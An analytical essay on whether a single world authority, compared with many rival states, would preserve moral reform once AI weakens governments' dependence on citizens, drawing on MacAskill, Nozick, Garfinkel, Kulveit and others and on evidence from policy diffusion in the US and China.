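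Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance of permanent totalitarianism within the next thousand years. He worries that shared dangers, such as climate change or engineered pandemics, will persuade governments to unite and watch their citizens more closely. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower and thinks some further cooperation is probably worthwhile. A later version of its profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These figures are little more than informed guesses.

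AI might also reduce the moral change that comes from new generations. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the values of their children, and of the AI systems that may come to outnumber humans, they might pass on their own mistakes. A dictator could have subjects who sincerely approved of the regime and never needed watching. A state in a world of many states could also fix its people's values like this, but it would still have neighbours with different values.

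### One society or a hundred

A simple model shows how the number of societies might affect moral correction. Suppose every society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of giving up a wrongful practice. The probability that a single society keeps it for a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If there are 100 societies and they decide independently, the probability that all of them keep it that long is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045 per cent.

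The second figure means only that at least one society will almost certainly reform. If reforms didn't spread, about 90 of the 100 societies would still have the practice after a century, and a person in a randomly chosen society would be as likely to suffer from it as a person under a world government. Having many societies helps most people only if the first reform spreads. With 100 societies, the first reform would come after about ten years on average, compared with 1,000 years for a single society. Even if it took another two centuries to reach all the others, the practice would end nearly 800 years sooner.

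Real societies are not independent. If the 100 societies belonged to five blocs, and every member of a bloc always did the same thing, the chance that none reformed in a century would rise to about 61 per cent. Shared religions, alliances and AI systems could make societies act more alike.

Societies also take up new wrongs. Suppose that one which has given up the practice has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of taking it up again. In the long run, about half of the 100 societies would have the practice at any time, and a single world society would have it about half the time. More generally, the average share is

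yearly chance of adopting ÷ (yearly chance of adopting + yearly chance of giving up)

The number of societies does not appear in this formula. Contact between societies lowers the average only if it encourages reforms more than wrongs. If contact tripled the chance of giving up the practice and left the chance of adopting it unchanged, the share would fall from a half to a quarter. The histories of slavery, sterilisation and colonial conquest do not provide reliable figures for either chance.

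Having many societies would make the worst outcome less likely, even if it didn't change how common a harmful practice was on average. With 100 independent societies, some would almost always be free of the practice and could serve as examples. A single society would sometimes impose it on everyone, and if that society locked in its laws at such a time, the practice might never end.

### Could a singleton correct itself?

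Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 mainly because of its own religious movements and party politics, so a world government might also reform through internal debate. It would have far more potential campaigners among its billions of citizens than any one country has, which might raise its yearly chance of reform well above 0.1 per cent. But the British government of 1806 wanted to look responsive partly because it had suppressed other reform societies during a war. A government whose soldiers, officials and workers were machines would depend much less on its people's goodwill. To stay open to reform, it would need elections and courts that could overrule it, and if it ignored them, there would be no foreign government to help.

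Once a singleton had decided on a reform, it could apply it everywhere. Slavery lasted in Brazil until 1888, more than half a century after the British Parliament voted to end it in British colonies. A world authority could have freed people in both places with one law, and slave-ship captains could not have evaded it by changing flags. A singleton's reform in the model would come later on average than the first reform among 100 societies but would reach everyone immediately, though the authority could impose a mistake just as quickly.

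A world government might also try to replace the criticism that rivals once provided, for example by having AI systems search for the strongest objections to its laws and letting citizens judge them. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to design an institution so that only chosen processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change it. MacAskill thinks even a dictator might decide to reflect or give up power, but he expects less reflection under a dictatorship, where the ruler would never have to answer an opponent.

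AI may help less with morals than with science, because governments have no agreed way to test an argument that an accepted practice is wrong, as engineers can test a bridge. A 2026 episode of the Forethought podcast discussed why intelligent AI systems need not converge on good values, and the danger that people will reject AI's moral conclusions because they look weird, and so lock in something mediocre. The case against slavery would have looked strange to most European governments in 1700. Reflection may also take time that AI cannot save. A November 2026 article by Stefan Torges in Forethought's newsletter is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming."

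In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people in a safe and stable world would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He also considered limits on competition, such as rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. A culture can win by having more children or stronger armies without being morally better.

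Hanson replies that expert deliberation has probably done little to change values so far. His larger objection is that a central power strong enough to enforce a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Competition might also make values converge eventually, but Hanson guesses that regulators would do so much faster. He suspects that many people want such limits because they think they already know the best values, though he says MacAskill is less confident of this.

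MacAskill is right that competition is a poor test of morals, since the trade in guns and captives rewarded kingdoms that raided their neighbours. But this does not answer Hanson's objection to the remedy, because a regulator would have to decide which kinds of competition to allow, and its own moral errors would affect that choice. MacAskill acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

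AI could also make public argument less useful, even in a world of many states. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labels speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, who predicts that people will be able to enter any conclusion, including a moral one, and get the arguments most likely to convince a chosen audience. Kokotajlo also quotes a suggestion that most people may already live in a world where it is dangerous to take arguments at face value. If people stopped listening to arguments they could not trust, foreign critics would change fewer minds, and 100 governments could each use persuasive AI to defend their own mistakes.

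This is a reason to expect less from rivalry, but it hardly shows that a singleton would do better. A world authority could ban persuasive AI everywhere, which rival states might find hard to agree on. It could also keep the technology for itself, and then people would hear only its arguments.

### Autocracy, federation or treaty body

How much a singleton would lose depends on what kind of government it is.

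| Form | Comparison | Pressure on the authority | Refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | Whatever the ruler permits | Very little, if machines do the work and the fighting | None |
| Democratic federation | Between regions that make their own laws | Elections, courts and regional governments | In another region, unless federal law applies there |
| Limited treaty body | Between states | From member states that can refuse it money or new powers | In another state, except from the treaty's own rules |

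An autocracy would lose more of this correction than any other world order. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would probably do great harm, because people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. But seizing power through AI might select for technical foresight instead. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have lasting effects, but finds no evidence in his essay that those effects would make the future predictably better or worse. Still, even a dictator no crueller than most people could do lasting damage, because they would have moral blind spots and nobody could overrule their decisions.

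If the first AGI project might become a world government, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democracies to run it, under a temporary agreement. If one member became more authoritarian, the others could resist. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that extending control from one person to 100 million increases the number of people who share it by eight orders of magnitude, whereas extending it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. In a survey of 24 countries that they cite, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

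Comparing population sizes is a poor way to measure moral diversity. A hundred million people may share the same blind spot, and those left out may be the ones who suffer from it. The victims of the slave trade and colonial conquest had no vote in the countries responsible. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer excluded countries large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, but those countries would struggle to enforce these promises against a coalition with superintelligence. A coalition of democracies would still preserve far more internal criticism than an autocracy.

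A treaty body could leave some of this correction in place. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution might need to control only extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised travel into space. States could then keep different laws on punishment, marriage or the treatment of animals, and people could compare the results and move. States could no longer threaten one another with conquest, a threat that has pushed some governments to reform and others to commit new wrongs. But a treaty body would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton only if it could defeat any threat to its supremacy, including one from its own members. MacAskill warns that a world that at first commits to only a few minimal moral norms could later lock in many more. If the treaty body extended its powers in this way, its members might be unable to stop it.

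## Would rivalry among AI-equipped states still favour reform?

Even if no single authority gained control of the world, rivalry might stop favouring reform. Past rivalry rewarded some reforms because states drew their strength from their people. Kant expected rulers to allow more liberty because it strengthened commerce, and Russia's war minister wanted to end serfdom so that the army could train a large reserve. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government could mistreat its people without falling behind its rivals.

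### What states get from their people

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fill the army and police, and run offices and courts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may have done more than elections to make states serve their people. A government competing with its neighbours wanted educated workers and willing soldiers, so it had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd.

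AI could shrink this reward by reducing labour's share of income. Suppose that freeing serfs, or teaching every child to read, makes workers 10 per cent more productive. In a standard model of production, national output is then multiplied by 1.1ˢ, where *s* is labour's share of income. In the United States that share has been about 60 per cent for more than a century, so output would rise by about 6 per cent. If AI did most of the work and labour's share fell to 5 per cent, output would rise by about 0.5 per cent. A ruler who cared only about power and expected the reform to cost 2 per cent of output would adopt it in the first case but not in the second.

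Rivalry gave states little reason to help people whose suffering enriched the state, such as captives sold for guns. Some reforms also had other causes. For example, politicians often gave women the vote to win elections. AI therefore mainly threatens the reforms that made people more useful to their governments.

### Who would hold power?

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made an early version of this argument in 2021, using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They hold that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and much to fear from a revolt. Industry gave elites less to fear from voters, because factories are harder to divide up than landlords' estates and factory owners benefit from schools. It also brought crowded cities and mass armies, which made it more dangerous to refuse ordinary people's demands.

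Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, and machines could put down protests. Most people might live on welfare payments, and taxing investors to raise those payments would disrupt the economy less than it does now. Voters might therefore demand more, and elites would have more to lose from democracy. He gave roughly a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still existed. Part of his case is that democracy has been common for only two of the fifty centuries since states appeared, though other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer than two centuries.

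In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare future governments with those that live on oil revenue and have little financial reason to educate their people. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect taxes on AI companies to become similarly important elsewhere. Competition between states would make matters worse, because a government that used these taxes to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

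They also expect countries to admit fewer immigrants, since countries accept them mainly for their work. This would weaken the protection that Gibbon saw in being able to flee abroad. Protestant states had economic as well as religious reasons to welcome the skilled refugees whom Louis XIV drove out of France. A dissident with no useful skills would have to rely on a foreign government's sympathy or its wish to embarrass a rival.

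Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people in charge could lose control. States that rely on human officials and commanders may fall behind those that let AI decide, so each state has reason to hand over more decisions. Ministers might still sign laws, but AI systems would draft them, advise on them and carry them out. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each system did what its users asked.

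| | Who gains power | What rivalry among states does | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | Elites | Plays little part | None |
| Drago and Laine | Owners of AI and the governments that tax them | Punishes generous states | Strong democratic institutions and an economy that still needs people |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems and institutions that nobody controls | Speeds up the transfer of decisions to AI | Measuring and limiting AI's influence, though they know of no complete plan |

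These differences matter for the correction argument. The danger Garfinkel describes comes from inside each country, so a world government would face it too. If Drago and Laine are right, rivalry itself would push states to treat people worse. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, foreign criticism might persuade a government's ministers but change little, because they would no longer be making the decisions.

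*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because governments would still need workers and soldiers early on, and people who saw they were losing influence could use strikes, elections or new laws to slow the change.

### A future that nobody chose

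Technology has previously changed which kinds of state can survive. Drago and Laine summarise an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Garfinkel's article with Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariot-riding elite, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

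AI could have the opposite effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state survives only if it has at least 80 per cent of the strength of the strongest state. A democracy has a strength of 10 and an autocracy has a strength of 9, so both survive. AI then makes possible an automated dictatorship with a strength of 20 and a democracy with a strength of 14 that shares its AI income generously. The generous democracy would be a better place to live than any earlier country, but it would not survive, because survival would now require a strength of 16.

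In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they won most fights over territory. An evolutionary future need not be bad. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, he says that the people living in such a future would probably find it reasonable, so he asks what people would have chosen beforehand. This matters for moral reform because competition could also remove the people who would have objected.

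Assadi says three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give states an advantage but nobody wants, such as the automated dictatorship in the example. States that coordinated strongly could ban them by treaty. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that states could ignore their rivals. In the example, the generous democracy would survive if a state needed only half the strength of the strongest to defend itself.

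Each condition has a drawback. A world government would remove the outside correction that this arrangement was supposed to keep, and Assadi warns that it could become a global tyranny. A strong defence would protect bad governments as well as good ones. Before ocean navigation improved, distance protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farming peoples. A dictatorship with equally secure borders could keep its prisons, and other states could do little except criticise it and take in anyone who escaped.

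Coordination would preserve more of the correction, and it sometimes works without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves. States find coordination harder because they hide information from one another and cannot bind future governments. Assadi suggests that governments might deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or build machines together to enforce it. But a 2015 programming contest showed how one side could rig such machines. Contestants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct to expert judges, and the winning program could certify an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

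Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the three probabilities on the right were 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 per cent. Allowing for a 10 per cent chance that people die out or lose control to AI first would reduce that minimum to about 19 per cent. These figures are illustrations, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

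The formula assumes that competition will certainly win if all three conditions are absent. Assadi's own evidence suggests that this could take a long time. Many countries have stayed competitive despite the cost of restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that this freedom to make costly choices may be temporary. Economies now grow faster than populations, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every costly institution. If technological progress ended, or if people could copy digital minds until the population outgrew the economy, states might have much less room for such choices.

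### Would reputation, votes or wealth be enough?

Reputation can influence a government that does not depend on its people's work. Saudi Arabia already relied largely on oil revenue when rivalry with Egypt helped push it to abolish slavery in 1962. But it also needed American protection, and a state whose machines could defend it might care less about its allies' opinions. Governments also tend to copy successful states. Many people abroad admired Germany's economic recovery in the 1930s, and if automated dictatorships outperformed other states, governments might copy their laws.

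Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could change what people admire. In the past, a culture that badly harmed its own people tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. If AI systems produced and spread most of a country's culture, harmful ideas could survive even if the people who held them did badly. Emulation would then continue but be a less reliable source of reform.

Citizens might also keep political control after their labour lost its value, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. In *AI and the Economic and Informational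 Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expects AI to increase inequality and social tension in advanced democracies, but thinks that growth and capable democratic governments may soften the effects.

The oil evidence supports this reply for established democracies, but it may understate the risk from AI, because Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who lived mainly on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Elections would protect citizens only if judges, police and soldiers, or the machines that replaced them, enforced the results.

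The last reply is that AI could make people so rich that treating everyone decently would cost very little. If a basic income took 20 per cent of output today and the economy grew tenfold, the same income would take 2 per cent. Even that small cost could matter under rivalry, because a competitor could invest the 2 per cent instead. Suppose growth is proportional to investment, and a state that invests everything grows by 30 per cent a year. A state that spends 2 per cent on its people would grow by 29.4 per cent. A rival that invested everything would be about 10 per cent ahead after 20 years and about 59 per cent ahead after a century. Most states could probably survive a 10 per cent gap, so Drago and Laine's worry about basic incomes seems more serious over a century than over a few decades.

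Assadi discusses Garfinkel's related argument that wealth makes conflict less attractive. A rich neighbour offers more to steal, but each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, and Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger. The argument depends on human psychology and may not hold for AI systems that make decisions, or for governments that want to be stronger than their rivals however rich they are.

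A state's wealth also does not determine who receives it. Between 1995 and 2014 Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource revenues, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. From 1971 to 2010 child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's rulers had faced a long rebellion in the south, which neighbouring communist South Yemen supported. Rivalry with South Yemen therefore helped to make Oman's rulers more generous by making the rebels more dangerous. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

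### Rules for AI itself

AI rules are already spreading between states in much the same way as earlier reforms. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year. South Korea passed a broad AI law a few months after the European Union did, and both laws put stricter duties on higher-risk uses. Competition has also put pressure on these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the EU's requirements, partly because of concerns about European companies' competitiveness.

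The United States and China have begun to coordinate on AI but have put little in writing. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments issued statements saying they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a dialogue on the subject for November. China's statement was one page long and gave few details.

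Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Bessent ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Both governments had put the September plans in written statements, but this account of the November agreement comes from Bessent's interview. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

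An earlier promise was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a written White House statement. Neither promise included a way for one country to check the other's conduct. Checking would be difficult, because an outsider who sees a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer considered the target or just approved the software's suggestion.

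A firm rule on human involvement could help preserve one of the old restraints on governments, since people can refuse an order to attack. The more people the rule required, the stronger that restraint would be. A government that needs thousands of soldiers to suppress a protest has to worry about their opinions, but one that needs only one officer to approve the actions of a thousand drones can choose someone loyal.

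## Can a single world order keep variety and experiment inside it?

A single authority could prevent conquest and arms races but let its regions make different laws, as many federal countries already do. Published figures on how those laws turned out would let people compare them. A badly governed region would come under pressure as workers and businesses left, and its people could find refuge in another region.

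The difficulty is the power a central government would have over its regions. Raynal could print his banned book in Geneva because the French police had no authority there. In a world federation, a region could protect a dissident only as long as that government allowed it to.

### Many communities under one authority

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known design of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for one community to be best for all of them, and that nobody knows enough to plan an ideal society in advance. He therefore proposed a framework in which people can found any community that others will join. A community could be communist or strictly puritan, as long as its members were free to leave. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) quotes Nozick's line that "utopia will consist of utopias". Communities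 would lose their members if nobody wanted to live in them, and people would imitate the successful ones.

Nozick gave the central authority few tasks. It would stop communities from attacking one another, settle disputes they could not settle themselves, and protect each person's right to leave. The most important problem for a singleton is how to control an authority strong enough to do this. Nozick set that problem aside because he had nothing special to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances.

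The right to leave also protects people less when leaving is expensive. Suppose a worker has ten working years left and could earn 100 a year elsewhere, but moving would cost her 200 in lost property and retraining. She is better off staying as long as her community lets her keep more than 80 a year. The community can therefore leave her with up to a fifth less than she could earn elsewhere without losing her.

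Children cannot choose where to live, and Nozick saw that they would need to learn about other ways of life before they could choose as adults. Their parents may have joined a community to keep them from learning about those alternatives. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let parents in Wisconsin's Amish community, a traditional Christian group, take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling helped the Amish preserve their way of life, but it meant that anyone who later wanted to leave the community had less education.

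Ramsahoye applies Nozick's framework to a world with advanced AI and warns that if communities are very open, one culture might replace all the others. But if they seal themselves off, a cruel community could last indefinitely, because its members could neither leave nor hear criticism from outside. Ramsahoye wants borders open enough for people and moral arguments to cross, but strong enough to prevent a hostile takeover. The right degree of openness is hard to determine, since a persuasive argument from outside may look like an attack to the people whose customs it threatens.

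### Experiments and laws that expire

MacAskill hopes that variety will lead to better moral views, whereas Nozick would be content for communities to remain different. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls for a "morally exploratory world". According to Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he asks how to build a society in which "over time, our moral views improve". He suggests charter cities, which would have their own laws and could try out different social systems. His example is Shenzhen, where China allowed freer markets from 1979 before extending similar reforms to the rest of the country. He also favours free speech and fairly free migration, partly because where people choose to move is evidence about which societies are better to live in.

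Migration is better evidence of what suits migrants than of what is right. Many Europeans moved to slave-owning colonies because they could grow rich there, and the enslaved people could not leave.

MacAskill has since used the word "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a very good future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests that such a society would have little risk of catastrophe, let many moral views flourish, and make major decisions thoughtfully. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society and with fixing urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill argues that past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and that fixing problems one at a time gives no guidance on which to put first when superintelligence raises many at once.

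His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes keeping many futures possible and making its institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims can conflict, because institutions that are hard to overturn are also hard to correct.

Laws that expire could reduce this conflict. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless lawmakers renew them. If AI greatly speeds up events, the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Madison replied that regular expiry would make property less secure and might leave a country without a government.

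A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But those countries could have refused, a choice the regions of a singleton would not have.

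Expiry dates have sometimes forced a government to reconsider. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in June 2015 partly because the law behind it had just expired. But renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979.

### What American states copy

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. The children's health insurance programme that Congress created in 1997 comes close to his ideal. Congress paid most of the cost but let each state design its own version. Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) found that states were more likely to copy programmes that worked.

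A policy's success in other states mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies. States looked to others with similar politics, populations and budgets rather than simply copying their neighbours. If governments generally learn this way, a humane reform that costs money may get less attention than a cheap one that works equally well.

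Governments also need time to learn. Shipan and Volden compare two responses to COVID-19 in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*. In spring 2020, 38 states issued stay-at-home orders within little more than two weeks, before anyone could see how well the orders worked. Mask mandates spread more slowly, between April and August. By then, one study had estimated that early mandates in 15 states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases, and some governors who had opposed mandates changed their minds. American states also benefited from being able to observe other countries, since part of the evidence came from Japan and other places where most people wore masks.

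The broadest evidence suggests that US states have become less willing to learn from states governed by the other party. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, tracked 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had adopted it, but since then it has been whether states controlled by the same party had.

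Voters in those states wanting the same things seems to explain only part of this. When DellaVigna and Kim allowed for voters' opinions and migration between states, the estimated influence of similar voting patterns fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but that of shared party control hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. They warn that such estimates mostly describe patterns and do not establish causes. In a more direct test, they examined states where one party had just gained control of the governorship and both houses of the legislature. In cases since 1990, these states became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a law that suited the party in power, relative to one that suited its opponents. They found no such effect before 1990.

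Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, shows the change. It began in 1966, and 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four. How a state voted did not predict when it joined. In the 2010s the federal government offered to pay at least 90 per cent of the cost of extending Medicaid to more people. Republican states were slower to accept, although more of their residents would have benefited.

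DellaVigna and Kim also found that party control now influences the spread of both policies that economists had found effective and those they had found ineffective. Fifty states that copy along party lines offer much less variety than fifty that decide independently. If a world federation had a few worldwide parties, its regions might also come to copy along party lines.

Competition among regions can also discourage reform. In the early twentieth century, textile owners in the American South employed children, and opponents of stricter laws elsewhere warned that factories would move there. Congress tried to restrict child labour nationally in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck the law down, and a lasting federal limit came only in 1938. A central authority can stop regions from undercutting one another, but a world authority would itself face no outside competition. In *A Brief Chat on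 World Government*, an informal online discussion, one participant imagines a coordinating body above small competing states but expects it to be badly designed because it would have no rivals. A commenter replies that internal politics, not foreign competition, keeps the American government stable.

### How China runs its experiments

A central government can run experiments itself. China's ministries often test a policy in a few places before deciding whether to apply it nationally. Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 46 per cent never became national policy, so the government did not simply approve whatever it tested.

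Under official guidance, test sites should be "fairly representative" of the country. Yet in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the participating places were richer on average than the others. Political connections influenced which places ministers chose, and local officials with good prospects of promotion were especially keen to take part. During a trial, local governments increased spending in the policy area by more than 5 per cent, but other places did not do the same when the policy became national.

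Trials held mostly in rich counties can mislead the centre. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 3 per cent in rich counties and lowers them by 3 per cent in poor ones, and the country has equal numbers of each. The average effect is zero. If 80 per cent of the test sites are rich, the trial will show an average gain of 1.8 per cent (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3).

Wang and Yang found a similar pattern in a reform that gave counties more control over their finances. Richer counties gained, poorer ones lost, and the projected average effect across China was about zero. The trial began in richer counties but later reached many poorer ones, and the government never extended the reform to the whole country. Including poorer counties in the trial may have kept the government from mistakenly adopting the reform nationwide on the basis of the early results.

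The central government also seems to have mistaken luck for success. Some counties received unexpected income from land sales during a trial, for reasons unrelated to the policy. If every test county gained 10 per cent more land revenue, the estimated chance of national adoption rose by about 44 percentage points. That effect is too large to take literally, but it suggests that officials did not properly allow for the windfall.

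Site selection would be an even bigger problem for moral questions. Ministries tended to avoid places with recent unrest, where people may have had the strongest complaints about existing policy. A centre that permits experiments can also reduce their number. Chinese ministries began 76 experiments in 2013 but about half as many in 2020, partly because some ministries had taken direct control of their local offices.

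### A region that keeps forced labour

Suppose one region of a world federation lets creditors confine debtors who cannot repay and force them to work, and most people elsewhere consider this gravely wrong. The central government could ban the practice, guarantee the workers a way to leave, or leave the region alone and hope that criticism persuades people there to end the practice.

The labour is forced because the workers cannot leave, so guaranteeing them a way out would not be much of a compromise. If federal officers helped anyone who wanted to go, most of the practice would end, and the region could fairly complain that the centre had overruled its law. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though other libertarians disagree. Anyone who writes even a very short list of common rules therefore has to take a side on a moral question.

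The United States before its Civil War shows the harm in letting a region keep a practice that others have abolished. By 1804 every northern state had abolished slavery or passed a law to end it gradually. Southerners could see that the North prospered without it, yet the number of enslaved people in the country rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Slavery ended only after a war and a constitutional amendment that bound every state.

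But the country's common rules had also protected slavery. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and required free states to give up people who had escaped. A federal law of 1850 denied alleged fugitives a jury trial and paid the official who decided each case $10 for sending the person into slavery but $5 for releasing them. Thousands of black Americans fled to Canada, where American law did not apply. If the same constitution had governed the whole world, they would have had no other country to flee to.

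According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview summary, MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the American Constitution, because the convention locked in a way of making decisions that left room for experiment. The comparison is apt, but the delegates also locked in protections for slavery because they needed the southern states to join. The founders of a world federation might face similar demands.

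In 1829 the British colonial authorities in Bengal banned sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. Indian reformers such as Rammohan Roy had campaigned against the custom. Ramsahoye cites the ban as an example of contact between cultures ending a local wrong. Three decades later, British officials in India wrote the ban on gay sex that spread to many other colonies. Colonial authorities imposed both laws and thought both were moral, so their confidence was no guide to which law was a mistake.

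Common rules can limit this danger by setting a minimum level of protection and leaving each region free to exceed it. Article 53 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, provides that nothing in the Convention reduces the rights people have under national law. The American rule on escaped slaves, by contrast, stopped free states from protecting people who reached them.

The amendment that abolished American slavery in 1865 shows why it matters that states can go beyond a national minimum. It allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, and southern states then leased prisoners, most of them black, to mines and plantations. States were free to set a stricter rule, and several have removed the exception from their own constitutions since Colorado did so in 2018. California's voters rejected a similar change in 2024.

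This approach does not settle disputes about who deserves protection. A region that gives rights to animals or AI systems may regard its neighbours' treatment of them as a serious crime, while the neighbours see no victim. The approach also does nothing about a wrong that every region accepts.

### Weak points and remedies

| What could go wrong | Possible remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
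| The centre decides what to test and where | Let regions act without permission, and choose sites for central trials by lottery | Yes, in federal countries and in some national trials |
| Leaving is too costly | A right to settle in any region and use its schools and services | Partly, within countries and the EU |
| Similar AI systems make regions think alike | Systems that separate groups build from different data and principles | Only on a small scale |
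| The centre breaks its promise of autonomy | A regional veto, and regional control of some essential resources | Vetoes have worked, but never against a government with AI forces |

Mexico tested cash payments to poor families in the late 1990s by randomly choosing 320 of 506 villages to receive them first. This prevented officials from selecting only promising places. Evidence that children's schooling and health had improved helped the programme survive a change of government. A lottery suits policies with measurable results, but a government cannot use one to determine whether a group of people deserves rights.

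Leaving can be hard even within one country. China's household registration system has long limited migrants' access to schools and other services in the cities where they work. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that states could not make newcomers wait a year for welfare payments. EU citizens can live in any member state, but to stay longer than three months they usually need work or enough money to support themselves. These arrangements do little to help a child, or someone whose family would disown her for leaving.

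Dependence on similar AI systems would be harder to notice. Suppose ten regions each ask an AI adviser to look for serious moral errors in their laws, and each adviser has a 50 per cent chance of missing a particular error. The chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 per cent if the advisers fail independently, but 50 per cent if every region uses the same system and gets the same answer.

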